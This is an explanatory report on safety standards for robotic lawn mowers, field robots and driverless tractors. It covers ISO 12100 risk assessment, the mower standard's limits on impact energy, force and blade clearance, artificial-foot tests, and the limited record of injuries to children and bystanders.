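# Safety standards for autonomous machines working outdoors among unpredictable bystanders

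## The machines, the people near them and the kinds of safety standard

Autonomous outdoor machines are lawn mowers, tractors and other working vehicles that drive themselves in places where people and animals come and go. Much of the difficulty in making them safe is that people usually can't keep strangers away from machines in a garden, orchard or farmyard as they can in a factory. The main safety standards are EN 50636-2-107 and its international counterpart IEC 60335-2-107, which cover robotic lawn mowers, and ISO 18497, which covers automated farm machinery. ISO 12100, the general standard for all machinery, gives designers a method for assessing risks and deciding how to address them.

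### Four classes of machine

A robotic mower is a battery-powered lawn mower that cuts without a person steering it. It is the autonomous outdoor machine that most people have encountered. Segway Navimow (2026) announced its one millionth unit in April 2026, and Husqvarna reports more than four million customers. Husqvarna's Automower 450V Nera weighs 15 kg and cuts a strip 24 cm wide with three pivoting razor blades. Mammotion's 2026 Luba 3 AWD weighs 19 kg and has two six-blade discs that spin at 2,700 to 3,000 revolutions a minute.

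Robotic mowers are slow. Segway Navimow lists a top mowing speed of 0.8 metres per second, a slow walk, for one current model. At that speed a 15 kg mower has about 5 joules of kinetic energy, roughly that of a half-kilogram book after falling one metre. A bump from it is a nuisance, at least to an adult. The danger is the blade. A small STIHL mower runs at 4,450 revolutions a minute with a cutting width of 20 cm, which implies a blade-tip speed of about 47 metres per second.

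Field robots, the self-driving machines used on farms and in orchards, can have far more kinetic energy than the mower. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019) describes a New Zealand orchard platform that weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and drives at up to 3 metres per second. That gives it up to 8,550 joules, nearly 1,800 times the mower's figure. The picking arms and spray booms mounted on it also have moving parts, but the hazards Bell identified for autonomous driving were impact and crushing by the vehicle itself.

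A driverless tractor is usually an ordinary farm tractor with sensors and a computer in place of the driver. It weighs several tonnes without an implement and does most fieldwork at a speed between a walk and a run. An eight-tonne tractor moving at 3 metres per second has 36,000 joules of kinetic energy. The implement is also a hazard, since it may be much wider than the tractor and full of blades, tines or rotating shafts. An autonomous feed mixer moves more slowly, at about walking pace, and can weigh a tonne or more when loaded. It blends silage and other feed in a tub with augers, then drives through the barn and drops the ration in front of the cattle. It can crush a person against a wall or a feed fence, and it works in the farmyard, where the farmer's children may well be playing.

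### Bystanders

A bystander is a person or animal near the machine who neither operates it nor has been trained to work around it. ISO 12100 covers only human bystanders, because its scope excludes harm to domestic animals. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national edition with the same text as the current ISO 12100 of 2010, requires designers to consider people other than the user. It distinguishes operators of adjacent machines, who understand the hazard, from office staff, who at least know the site rules, and from visitors and members of the public, "including children", who probably know neither.

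A factory employer can protect workers in ways that the machine's designer does not have to build in, such as safe working procedures, supervision, permits, protective equipment and training. ISO 12100 counts all of these as the user's share in reducing risk. They work because someone knows who will be near the machine. A child who climbs through a hedge and reaches a machine outdoors will have had no training and will not be wearing protective equipment.

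The most robust of the person detectors that Bell tested in orchards worked by detecting the bright lidar reflection from high-visibility vests. Within 4 metres it missed nobody who wore one, but bystanders do not wear them. Bell's hazard list also includes people in the robot's path who may be in any pose, unaware of the robot, hidden behind something, or running out at the last moment. Weeds in those orchards can grow 0.8 metres high, nearly the height of a two-year-old. Bell also expected curiosity to draw people towards the robot, and classed this as reasonably foreseeable misuse, the standard term for behaviour that a designer did not intend but should have predicted. Written warnings do little to address these hazards, because small children and animals cannot read, and a walker who approaches from the side may never see the sign.

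### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

The designer first defines the limits of the machine, which are its intended use, its foreseeable misuse, its users, and the space and weather it works in. The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and decides whether that risk needs reducing. If it does, the designer reduces it and repeats the assessment.

Risk in this method is the severity of a harm combined with its probability. The probability depends on three things:

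- exposure, meaning how often and how long people are in the danger zone;
- the occurrence of a hazardous event, which may have a technical or a human cause;
- the possibility of avoiding the harm, which turns on how suddenly it comes, whether the person understands the danger, and whether they are agile enough to get away.

ISO 12100 has no formula for combining these, and a note in the text accepts that many applications will allow only a qualitative estimate.

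Designers must apply the remedies in a strict order. The first is inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard by changing the machine itself, for instance by limiting its mass and speed or by narrowing a gap until no part of the body fits through. Where that is impracticable or insufficient, the designer adds safeguards (guards and protective devices, such as a sensor that stops the machine). Information for use, such as warnings, labels and the manual, comes last and may not replace the other two. Standards Malaysia's text bases this order on experience, which shows that even well-designed safeguards fail or get bypassed and that people do not always follow instructions.

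One example is a two-year-old in a garden with a 15 kg robotic mower. The limits of the machine include a private lawn, an untrained owner and a child who lives in the house. The main hazard is the blades, which could take off a finger or a toe. The severity is therefore serious, and ISO 12100 requires the designer to consider the worst foreseeable harm as well as the most likely. Exposure is high because the child plays on the lawn and Husqvarna lists a maximum active time of 24 hours for the 450V Nera. The hazardous event might be the child sitting down in front of the mower or reaching under its edge for a ball. An adult can avoid a mower moving at 0.8 metres per second by stepping aside, but a toddler may walk up to it because it moves, and once a hand is under the housing the injury is instant.

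Under ISO 12100, a small number of accidents, or none, is not a reason to presume that the risk is low. A manufacturer therefore still needs to reduce the risk even if accident files contain few such cases.

The mower's low mass and low speed already address the risk of it bumping into someone. To reduce the risk from the blades, the designer can set them well in from the edge of the housing and use light, pivoting blades that swing back when they hit something hard. Pivoting blades still cut skin, however, and the housing must leave a gap for the grass to get in. The next step is to add safeguards. Current mowers have sensors that detect lifting and tilting, and some have a camera that detects objects. The last step is to give instructions in the manual. STIHL tells owners to keep children, bystanders and animals out of the working area while its mower is active. This is sound advice for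 parents, but it doesn't protect a child whose parent has gone indoors. The designer must tell the user about the risk that remains after all these steps, which is called the residual risk.

The designer must also check whether the remedies create new hazards. A parent who trusts the camera may leave the child alone on the lawn. Mowing at night protects the child but endangers hedgehogs, and ISO 12100 has no method for weighing one risk against the other.

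The exercise gives a different result for a heavy machine. Bell considered a smaller, lighter and slower platform but concluded that it was not an option for this project, so sensing and control had to reduce the risk. Bell then used a scheme from ISO 13849-1, a companion standard on control systems, to estimate the risk of a collision with the same robot in two settings, which differed only in the people around it and how closely anyone would be supervising. Bell rated severity as serious and exposure as frequent in both. For trials among project staff, Bell judged that people could avoid the robot under certain conditions, which gave a required performance level of d on a scale from a to e that grades how reliably a control system performs a safety function. For commercial use among untrained people, Bell judged avoidance "scarcely possible", which raised the requirement to e, the highest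 grade.

### Type A, B and C standards

Machinery standards form a hierarchy of three types. A type A standard, such as ISO 12100, gives basic concepts and principles for all machinery. A type B standard covers one aspect of safety, such as noise or safety distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as interlocks, across many machines. A type C standard, such as the one for robotic mowers, sets detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines. Where a type C standard deviates from a type A or B standard, the type C standard takes precedence. Type C standards therefore need careful drafting, because a weak clause in one overrides a stronger clause in a more general standard.

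ISO 18497 covers tractors and farm machines. The final draft of its first part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), is a type B1 standard (the kind that covers one safety aspect) and is meant to guide the committees that will write type C standards for particular machines. The drafters chose this approach because farm machines differ too much in build and function for one set of detailed requirements to fit them all. ISO published this part in July 2024. It does not cover forestry, public roads or any machines built before publication.

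A mower designer has detailed rules to follow, while an orchard robot designer may have only principles and a risk assessment to carry out. Bell had even less guidance, because no established standard applied to the kiwifruit robot during the project. Standards for automated vehicles in industry did not allow for the variability of an orchard, and the 2018 edition of ISO 18497 came out after the project had ended. Bell noted that even that edition called for designers to do a risk assessment.

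None of these documents is law by itself. According to the foreword in Standards Malaysia's edition, use of a standard is voluntary unless a regulator makes it mandatory, and compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations. The same is generally true elsewhere. In Europe, machinery standards are closely linked to law. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, ISO 12100 underpins all the machinery standards connected with the EU's Machinery Directive and with the Machinery Regulation that will replace it.

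The same notice reports that the second full draft of the revised ISO 12100 failed its vote, and that one of the main disputes still unresolved afterwards was over the term "tolerable risk". The term is widely used internationally, but EU machinery law does not recognise it. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a further draft, dated July 2026, with comments due by 14 September. The 2010 edition remains current until a new one is published.

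### Learned controllers and the open world

A learned controller is software whose perception or driving behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The vision systems on recent mowers are an example. Husqvarna offers one for its professional mowers that recognises picnic blankets, standing water and water hoses and steers around them. Engineers train such a model on many example images, and how it classifies a new image depends on what that image has in common with the examples.

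The rejected draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), had begun to address such software. It would have required designers to consider limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of training data, and to count "unintended self-evolving behaviour" among the causes of malfunction. The second requirement would not cover a model that has not changed since training but still fails to detect a child.

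An open world is a place of use whose objects, people and conditions nobody can fully list in advance. Mower makers still publish lists of objects. The web page for Segway Navimow's *Navimow X4 robot lawn mower* shows backpacks, cement pipes, an electric saw, balloons, chickens and a trampoline, among other things. Mammotion advertises "300+ Obstacle Avoidance". If that means 300 kinds of object, there are 44,850 possible pairs, even without accounting for posture, wet grass or low sun. The advertised figure also doesn't show how often the mower fails to detect one of these objects.

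A designer's list of things the machine could encounter may well include children, and it may include leaves, but it is unlikely to include a two-year-old who has burrowed into a heap of raked leaves and left one bare foot sticking out.

ISO 12100 also relies on lists. The designer has to identify the reasonably foreseeable hazards, and one condition for adequate risk reduction is that the designer has considered "all operating conditions". Nobody can list every operating condition in a garden, but the method is still useful because some protective measures don't depend on a complete list. A housing that keeps a foot away from the blades does so in leaves, in the dark and in the rain. A camera system that has to recognise the foot needs training images similar enough to what the camera records.

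## Documented injuries to people

Almost everything known about how lawn mowers injure people comes from mowers with a human operator. These injuries are the obvious baseline for judging robotic mowers, which cut the same lawns around the same families. Reports of people hurt by robotic mowers are scarce. That may be because the machines are safer, but hospitals and newspapers also often don't record what kind of mower caused an injury.

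### Operated mowers

Mowers injured about 85,000 people of all ages a year in the United States between 2005 and 2015, according to an estimate cited in *An Unusual Lawn Mower Injury*. *Pediatric Lawnmower Injuries* (Khansa, Pearson and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of more than 9,000 a year for children.

In a national study, Ren and colleagues estimated that 212,258 children needed emergency treatment for mower injuries from 1990 to 2014, according to a summary in *Updates from the Field* (2023) by I-CASH, a farm safety centre at the University of Iowa. That averages about 8,500 a year, but this figure is probably out of date because the rate per child fell by 59.9% over the period. If the rate fell steadily, the yearly number would have been about 5,000 by 2014.

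Khansa and colleagues write that the incidence has not fallen for decades. Ren and colleagues found otherwise, and their result deserves more weight because they measured the national rate over 25 years. Minor injuries may have become rarer while the worst ones did not, since Khansa and colleagues also cite hospitals in Ireland and Australia where injuries from riding mowers increased.

Khansa and colleagues reviewed the records of 142 children treated for mower injuries at one US trauma centre between 1994 and 2019. Riding mowers caused 76% of the injuries. In 69 cases, almost half, a riding mower ran into the child, 45 times while moving forward and 24 times in reverse. Another 29 children fell or jumped off a mower they were riding as passengers. Surgeons had to amputate in 38% of cases, mostly below the wrist or ankle. None of the children died.

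*Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* (Jennissen, Krupp and colleagues, 2023) reports worse injuries. Its survey recruited respondents through Facebook pages for survivors of mower accidents and their families, and collected 140 cases, all involving riding mowers. Of the injured children, 69% were bystanders. Where respondents knew the direction of travel, the mower was reversing in 59% of all cases and in 77% of those involving bystanders. Of the bystanders whose outcome was known, 97% had an amputation or another permanent disability.

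Families tend to join such groups after a catastrophe, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample does not represent all mower injuries. Children in the survey spent an average of 26 days in hospital, compared with 7.4 days at the trauma centre, and were twice as likely to have had an amputation. How the researchers found cases may also explain why reversing mowers account for most of the survey's cases, while mowers moving forward caused about two-thirds of the collisions at the trauma centre. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to what typically happens to a child hit by a mower.

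The survey is more useful for understanding how these accidents happen. Typically a child ran up to the mower from behind and the driver, unable to see or hear the child, backed up. Many of the children wanted a ride, and 73% of the bystanders whose history respondents knew had ridden on a mower before. The adult in charge had often looked away only briefly, to carry in groceries or attend to another child, and in some cases was also driving the mower.

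A human driver does little to protect a small child who approaches the machine from behind. It is hard to say how little, because a survey of injuries does not include cases in which the driver saw the child and stopped.

To prevent reversing accidents, the voluntary US standard has required most new riding mowers since September 2004 to stop cutting when the driver shifts into reverse. However, most of these mowers have an override, and the rule exempts mowers that can turn on the spot. Respondents described nine reversing accidents with mowers that lacked the feature and eight in which someone had deactivated it. US rules also require a push mower's blade to stop within three seconds of the operator letting go of the handle, but Khansa and colleagues report that some owners defeat this feature too, by tying the control down to keep the blade running.

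The most recent hospital series, Koskimäki and Sinikumpu's *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment* (2026), covers children under 13 who had surgery for lawnmower injuries to their limbs at Oulu University Hospital in northern Finland between 2009 and 2023. The ten children had a median age of four, and seven needed an amputation. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the injuries, and none of the children was operating the mower.

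Ten patients is a small sample, but unlike the Facebook survey's, it comes from a known population. The incidence was 1.1 cases per 100,000 children a year. At that rate, a hospital serving 60,000 children would see two cases every three years, so it would take a very long time to notice whether a new type of mower had changed the injury rate.

### Robotic mowers and field robots

The one clear account of a robotic mower injuring a person is in a recall notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2008). On 25 April 2008, the commission announced the recall of about 530 LawnBott mowers made by an Italian company and sold by US dealers in 2006 and 2007. A customer had lifted one and suffered minor cuts because the blades kept turning. The notice does not include the customer's age or the reason the blades failed to stop.

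The accident happened to a customer who had picked up the mower, not to a bystander. CPSC also warned that the gap at the side of the mower could let a foot past the shield and into the blades, though it listed no injury of that kind.

A British recall involved a more worrying fault but no reported injury. *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, a notice from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), describes a collision sensor that can stick after repeated contact with obstacles, so the mower may fail to detect the next one. OPSS rated the risk as serious and warned that vulnerable people in the working area could be injured. The listed serial numbers span about 16,500 machines. Because the sensor detects obstacles by contact, ordinary use could wear it out, and a test on a new mower would not have revealed the problem.

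Other recalls have been about fire. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* lists five reports to the company of overheating batteries, including two fires, and no reports of injury. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covers about 2,700 charging stations that could short-circuit when damp.

At least one reported failure damaged only property. In November 2025, a robotic mower belonging to a football club in Aurich, Germany, got stuck in wet ground and dug up the pitch, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Robot lawnmower wrecks club's soccer field in northwestern Germany* (2025). A person pushing a mower would have noticed the problem within seconds. A board member suspected that the sensors had malfunctioned.

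Consumer tests add evidence of a hazard, but not of injuries. The Star (2018) reported that two of eight robot mowers ran over dummy feet modelled on a crawling child's, and *Cutting edge robot mowers won't stop for toddler fingers, tests show* (The Star, 2022) described similar results for hands.

Recall notices, medical papers and press reports document one injury, but the true number is almost certainly higher. Workplace investigations, court files and Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, may well contain others.

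None of these sources covers field robots, so the mower literature cannot be used to estimate how often field robots hurt people. If a driverless tractor ran someone over, the case would be more likely to appear in a workplace investigation or an insurer's file than in a hospital study of lawn mowers. For a machine as heavy as the 1.9-tonne orchard platform that Bell described, even a reliable record with no minor injuries would be only slightly reassuring, because the first serious accident could kill someone.

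### Gaps in the record

Hospital records are a poor source of data on robotic mower injuries. ICD-10, the international system for coding diagnoses and causes of injury, has a single code for contact with a powered lawn mower, so researchers can identify the type of mower only if someone wrote it down. Khansa and colleagues sorted their cases into only two categories, push mowers and riding mowers.

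Case reports can be just as vague. The abstract of *Traumatic forefoot amputation in a 3-year-old boy caused by a lawnmower injury* (2025), a report from Austria, describes the surgery in detail but refers to the machine only as a lawn mower. The abstract alone doesn't show whether the mower was robotic, so this should not be counted as a robotic mower injury.

The same problem affects news reports. In June 2026 a mower seriously injured an 18-month-old boy in Tyrol, and the headline of Kurier's *Schwer verletzt* (2026) mentions only a lawn mower. According to the police account on stol.it, a news site in neighbouring South Tyrol, the boy's father was mowing behind a house when the boy ran towards the mower, slipped and got his right foot under the housing. Someone counting accidents from headlines could not have known that a person was operating the mower.

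National figures may cover only a fraction of the country. Santé publique France, the French public health agency, analysed mower accidents using records from a few hospitals that volunteered, and cautioned that the results represent only those hospitals' patients.

Calculating an injury rate requires knowing how many machines are in use and how many hours they run near people. Segway Navimow's million units and Husqvarna's four million customers give a rough idea of scale, but some older mowers may no longer be in use, and others may run every day in gardens with no children. The market forecasts cited in *Facing Danger*, a study of hedgehogs and robotic mowers, are in dollars rather than numbers of machines. Animal studies have the same problem. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* found that some mowers could kill hedgehogs but could not estimate how often mowers and hedgehogs would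 meet.

We can conclude little from the scarcity of reports. As a rough calculation, suppose a million children live in homes with robotic mowers, and those mowers cause severe injuries at the rate found in Oulu. About eleven of the children would need surgery each year. If they lived in a dozen countries and their hospitals recorded each case simply as a mower injury, everyone could easily miss the pattern. If the rate were ten times higher, there would be 110 cases a year, and surgeons and local reporters would probably have noticed. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence that robotic mowers are not severely injuring children at many times the usual rate, but it doesn't show whether they are as dangerous as operated mowers or much safer.

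The evidence is weaker still for minor injuries and near misses. A parent has no reason to tell anyone when a mower bumps a child's foot without hurting it. If the mower nicks a toe, the parent may put on a plaster and move the mower's boundary without reporting the injury. Manufacturers may log collisions, but a child and a tree could be hard to tell apart in the logs.

Recalls also miss accidents in which a mower worked as designed. When such a mower cuts a child who reached underneath it, there is no broken part to replace, and the manufacturer may attribute the accident to a parent who ignored the manual. A burnt battery, by contrast, is obvious evidence of a defect and probably leads to a warranty claim.

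Manuals and public advice also affect how many children come near a mower. Children's Health Ireland (2024), which runs children's hospitals in Dublin, treats at least two children each season after accidents with ride-on mowers. It tells parents to have another adult watch young children indoors during mowing. The retailer Biltema's *Clarification concerning Robot lawnmower LMR24, 17-380* (2018) gives owners much the same advice as STIHL does.

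If most owners follow such advice and keep children indoors during mowing, a low number of injuries reflects the parents' care as well as the mower's safety. It would not predict the risk in a family that lets the mower run while the children play. Keeping a toddler indoors for an hour on Saturday is also much easier than doing so whenever a robotic mower is out.

### Whether robotic mowers are safer

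*Robotic Lawn Mower Safety*, a page on an Australian website promoting the machines, makes the strongest version of the claim, that several million sales over 20 years have led to no reports of injuries needing emergency hospital treatment. The minor cuts in the LawnBott case don't contradict this. But hospitals seldom identify a mower as robotic, so reports would probably be lacking even if some injuries had occurred.

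The website also argues that a curious child faces little or no risk because the blades stop when the mower leaves the ground. That safeguard helps when someone picks the mower up, and it is the one LawnBott's customer needed, but it may not protect a child lying on the grass. Byggahus.se's *Fem faror med robotgräsklippare*, a Swedish guide to the dangers of robotic mowers, warns that the mower shuts off only after tilting to a certain angle, and that a foot or a paw is usually too small to tilt it that far.

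There are better reasons to expect fewer severe injuries from robotic mowers. Nobody can fall off one or roll it over onto themselves, and these accidents made up 26% of the cases that Khansa and colleagues reviewed. Another 14% of the children slipped under a mower while operating it or running beside it, which is less likely when nobody has to walk behind the machine. A 15 kg mower moving at walking pace is also much less likely to knock a child down and drive over them. Since it has no seat, children don't learn to run after it for a ride.

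How much safer a robotic mower is also depends on which mower it replaces. The case is strongest for a family that gives up a riding mower. Push mowers caused only 24% of the injuries at the trauma centre, and the children they hurt were 11 years old on average, compared with 6.3 for riding mowers. Push mowers seem to endanger mainly the older children who use them. Replacing one with a robotic mower does not obviously reduce the risk to a toddler, because an adult walks behind a push mower, while nobody may be watching a robotic one.

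The main objection is that robotic mowers run unattended and for far longer. If a family mows for an hour a week over a 26-week season, and a robotic mower in the same garden runs for five hours a day, the totals are 26 and 910 hours. The robotic mower would have to be 35 times safer per hour to cause the same number of injuries. This comparison is unfair if the mower runs while the children are at school or asleep, because it should count only the hours when a child and a running mower are on the lawn together. Owners can use a timer to cut those hours to almost none, but without one there could be hundreds in a summer.

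The lack of supervision matters more after contact than before it. Many drivers in the Facebook survey never saw the child, but a driver who hears a scream can switch off the engine. A robotic mower stops only if its sensors detect the contact, and there may be no adult close enough to help.

Light machines without riders probably cause fewer catastrophic injuries than riding mowers, but the injury record doesn't justify letting one run around an unsupervised toddler. Most of that record also covers older designs. Husqvarna launched its AI vision only in 2026, according to its *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety*. Years of experience with mowers that found obstacles by bumping into them can't show how often a camera system will mistake a child for something else.

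## Robotic mowers and the limits on harm from contact

For most of their history, robotic mowers have detected obstacles by bumping into them, and the mower standard permits this. The outside of the machine may touch a person if the contact is too weak to injure, but the blades may not touch anyone. This suits a garden because a bumper works much the same on people as on objects. The rule requires limits on how hard the machine may hit a person and on what size of foot the housing must keep away from the blades.

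The European version of the standard, EN 50636-2-107, dates from 2015. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, has since amended it in 2018 (A1), 2020 (A2) and 2021 (A3). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a similar but not identical international version, IEC 60335-2-107.

The European edition in force in December 2026 appears to be the 2015 text with all three amendments. nlfnorm.cz's *Safety of household and similar appliances*, an entry in a Czech database updated to September 2026, lists it as harmonised, so EU authorities presume that a mower built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers have been unable to rely on the text without the third amendment (A3) since October 2023. A fourth amendment, now in preparation, would remove one of the main limits.

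### Energy and force

According to SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of A3, a mower may strike an obstacle with at most 5 joules of kinetic energy. The force may not exceed 260 newtons in the first half-second after impact, or 130 newtons after that. A force of 260 newtons is about the weight of a 27 kg object, which most adults could tolerate for half a second. The lower limit is for a mower that keeps pushing, perhaps against a child with a wall behind them.

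Both force limits seem to come from factories. A3 refers to ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, for guidance on force. It allows 130 newtons of steady pressure on an adult's lower leg and twice that in a brief knock. The lower leg is a sensible guess at where a mower will hit someone who is standing, but it may hit another part of someone who is sitting or lying down.

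Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 12 kg mower moving at 0.5 metres per second carries 0.5 × 12 × 0.5² = 1.5 joules, well under the 5-joule limit. A 90 kg machine reaches the limit at only about 0.33 metres per second, less than half the top speed of the Segway Navimow model described earlier. Bell's 1.9-tonne orchard platform would have to slow to 7 cm per second. Keeping contact harmless by limiting its energy is practical for light machines, but becomes impractical well below the size of a tractor.

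For a light mower the force limit is harder to meet than the energy limit. In the test set out in IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), the mower runs into a rigid plate about 9 cm across, backed by a spring that takes 60 newtons to compress by one millimetre. If the 12 kg mower were perfectly rigid, the spring would have to absorb all 1.5 joules, and it would push back with about 424 newtons. To get down to 260, the mower needs a springy bumper or a floating cover that gives by about 7 mm. At the full 5 joules it would have to give by about 3.4 cm. (These figures ignore the push from the motors.)

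Testers run the mower into the plate five times and average the peak forces, so it can still pass if one hit exceeds 260 newtons.

### Keeping the blades away

A bumper is useful only if the mower stops before running over what it has hit. Under A3, the drive towards the obstacle must stop within a time t = D/v, where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the circle that the blade tips trace, and v is the speed of approach. This is how long the blades would take to reach the point of contact if the mower continued at full speed.

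If the blades are 0.15 metres behind the mower's front edge (D) and the mower moves at 0.5 metres per second (v), it has 0.3 seconds to stop. If it brakes evenly over that time, it travels 7.5 centimetres, so an object at the front edge ends up halfway to the blades. At 0.8 metres per second, the same mower would have 0.19 seconds. To allow more time, a designer has to slow the mower down or move the blades further back.

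The blades may keep spinning if the mower drives off in another direction and releases the sensor within three seconds. Otherwise, they must stop. Under the IEC text, if the sensor is still active ten seconds after the mower stopped, the mower must also shut down its drive until someone completes a restart procedure.

A different rule applies to lifting and tilting. When a lift or tilt sensor trips, the blades must stop within 2 seconds, and if the mower then tries to free itself, it must move in another direction with the blades still. The blade of the small STIHL mower described earlier spins at 4,450 revolutions a minute, so if it slowed evenly over 2 seconds, it would turn about 74 more times. That would be too slow to protect a hand already underneath.

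The UK committee thought the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates was excessive and voted against the standard, according to a notice at the start of the British Standards Institution's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015). The British Standards Institution still had to publish the standard because it was a member of CENELEC.

Tipping a 60 cm long mower to 60 degrees on its rear edge lifts the front edge 52 cm off the ground. Raising the front by 10 cm, which leaves more than enough room for a child's arm, tilts the mower by only about 10 degrees. The Swedish guide described the same weakness for feet and paws.

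The objection was to the 2015 text, and the sensors on mowers now on sale may well trip much sooner. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017), the second edition of the international standard, revised the sensor requirements, and A3 brought the European text into line with the major changes. Manufacturers can also use a more sensitive sensor than the standard requires.

### Artificial feet

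The 2015 standard tested the housing with an artificial adult foot. The tester put the mower on a hard, flat surface and pushed the foot under the housing from every side, tilting the foot by up to 15 degrees. The mower failed if the foot reached the path of the blades before the force reached 20 newtons or the housing lifted or moved.

The test's 20-newton force is about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. A child who slips on wet grass can push a foot much harder than that, though a light mower would then probably lift or slide. The test in effect checks the shape of the housing, and it does so on a flat floor, where the gap under the edge is the same all round. Most lawns have dips, which make the gap uneven.

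An adult's foot was an odd choice of test probe for a machine that works around families, since a child's foot fits through smaller gaps. According to the foreword in CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2018), the committee wrote amendment A1 to add a foot probe test for children. The new probe represents a standing child's foot, and the tester uses it in the same way as the adult probe. The IEC had added a probe for a standing child's foot to its own standard a month earlier.

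CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2020, amendment A2) added a test using a model of a kneeling child's foot. The important change was that the mower now had to be running. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020) describes the same test in detail. The mower drives with its blades on across a matting surface large enough for it to reach full speed. The tester places the foot in its path with the toes towards the machine, as if the mower were approaching a kneeling child from behind. There are ten test positions, but the tester can skip any that the mower's way of moving makes impossible.

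The foot stays in place until the mower has moved away, the mower has stopped and needs a manual reset, or 20 seconds have passed. The foot must never touch a moving blade. The IEC specifies the hardness and friction of the sole, presumably because grip affects whether a mower pushes off from a foot or climbs onto it. A note recommends a spike on the probe's knee to keep the probe from sliding.

This is a much better test than pushing a foot under a parked mower because the sensors, brakes, steering and housing all have to work together. The tester doesn't have to know which of them prevented an injury.

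### A crawling infant, a reaching hand and a child lying down

A mower that complies should back off from an infant who is crawling away from it, because the infant presents much the same target as the kneeling child. If the infant is crawling towards the mower, a hand reaches it first. A small hand flat on the grass is only about 2 cm high, so a bumper high enough to clear the grass may also pass over the hand without touching it.

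Suppose the hand is 10 cm long and slides under the bumper as far as the wrist before anything touches. The 12 kg mower from the earlier example needs another 7.5 cm to stop. Its blades are 15 cm behind the front edge, so the fingertips stop 2.5 cm inside the blade circle, even though the mower meets the D/v rule. Whether the blades cut them depends on the cutting height the owner has set. Designers can avoid this by lowering the front edge or moving the blades farther back, and some surely do.

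The mower is allowed to keep pushing with a force of 130 newtons, which is more than the weight of a nine-kilogram infant (88 newtons). On open grass the child would probably slide or topple before the force got that high, but a child against a fence can't slide away and could be subjected to the full force.

A four-year-old might reach under the side of the mower for a ball without touching the bumper or lifting the machine. The blades would then keep turning, and the housing would be the only protection. The IEC has one finger test that uses a straight finger with a round plate 5 cm across behind it, and another that uses a jointed finger on an extension handle. A small child's hand can fit through a gap less than 5 cm high, which would stop the plate. The test with a moving mower uses a foot, not a hand or an arm.

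A nearby adult can press the stop button. A3 requires one on top of the mower that is at least 35 mm across, works with a single push of no more than 30 newtons and overrides every other control. Restarting takes two separate actions, a code or a series of key presses, so a child who hits the button again shouldn't be able to restart the blades.

A child lying on the grass is easier to detect than a crawling infant's hand, since a torso is big enough to trip a bumper. But an outstretched arm lies as flat as the infant's hand and may be just as hard to detect, and long hair spread on the grass won't trip a bumper. The IEC also requires the contact surface to be no more than 15 cm above the ground, which is ankle height on a standing adult and head height on a child lying down. The 260-newton limit is the same for both, although a force that is safe for an adult's shin may not be safe for a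 toddler's face.

### Consumer tests with artificial limbs

The German consumer association Stiftung Warentest found a similar difference between upright and low targets. The Star reports that all eight mowers in the 2018 test detected a standing child, including the two that ran over the crawling child's feet. The kneeling-child test did not exist then.

The problem remained four years later. Jungfer (2022), in *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»*, reported that three mowers, made by Worx, Husqvarna and Stihl, would have earned a "good" on mowing alone. The testers criticised how safe the mowers they tried were around children and small animals. Mowers built to the older rules were still legitimately on sale at the time, because CENELEC had given national bodies until September 2022 to withdraw standards that conflicted with A2.

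The new foot test seems to have had an effect by 2024. Jungfer (2024), in *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*, reported that seven of eight mowers passed the European test for children's feet, while the eighth failed but was still on sale. Stiftung Warentest also applied its own stricter criteria, which covered arms as well as feet, and none of the eight earned an overall "good". Experienced testers can therefore judge a mower capable of injuring a child's arm or foot even though it meets the standard.

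There seem to be no openly published results from tests with artificial limbs from 2025 or 2026, although several organisations tested mowers in those years. Selbst ist der Mann's *Robot mower tested* (2025), a summary of the German DIY magazine's test, reports that one of eight mowers failed because of safety issues. The failed mower was presumably the one that scored 37 out of 100, since the others scored between 76 and 84. The summary gives no details of the failure, so it is unclear whether it involved an artificial hand.

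Consumer NZ's *Dreame A1* (2025), part of a review of 16 models, includes a safety score that only paying members can see. Consumer Reports' *3 Best Robotic Lawn Mowers of 2026, Expert-Tested and Reviewed* (2026) recommends three mowers with "ample safety features", but a list of features doesn't show how well they work. Many of the mowers now on sale rely on cameras, and a parent choosing one can't easily find out whether it would avoid injuring a hand in the grass.

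### The working area, with or without a wire

The other way to prevent injuries is to keep the mower where its owner expects it to be. Under A3, a mower running by itself may cross the boundary of its working area by no more than its own length. If someone puts it down outside the area, it may not operate more than 1 metre from the boundary. A mower 60 cm long can therefore cross the boundary by 60 cm and still comply, so a parent should leave some space between the boundary and a sandpit.

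If the mower loses a signal it needs to recognise the area, it may move no more than 1 metre, and the blades must stop within 5 seconds. At 0.8 metres per second it covers that metre in 1.25 seconds, so it could stand still for almost four seconds with its blades turning. When testers introduce an electronic fault, both limits double, and the mower then needs a manual restart.

Older mowers follow a wire buried around the lawn. A3 also allows "a pre-programmed area", which covers mowers that use satellite, camera or laser positioning with a stored map. A camera-guided mower without a wire therefore has to meet the same boundary and lost-signal rules as one with a wire.

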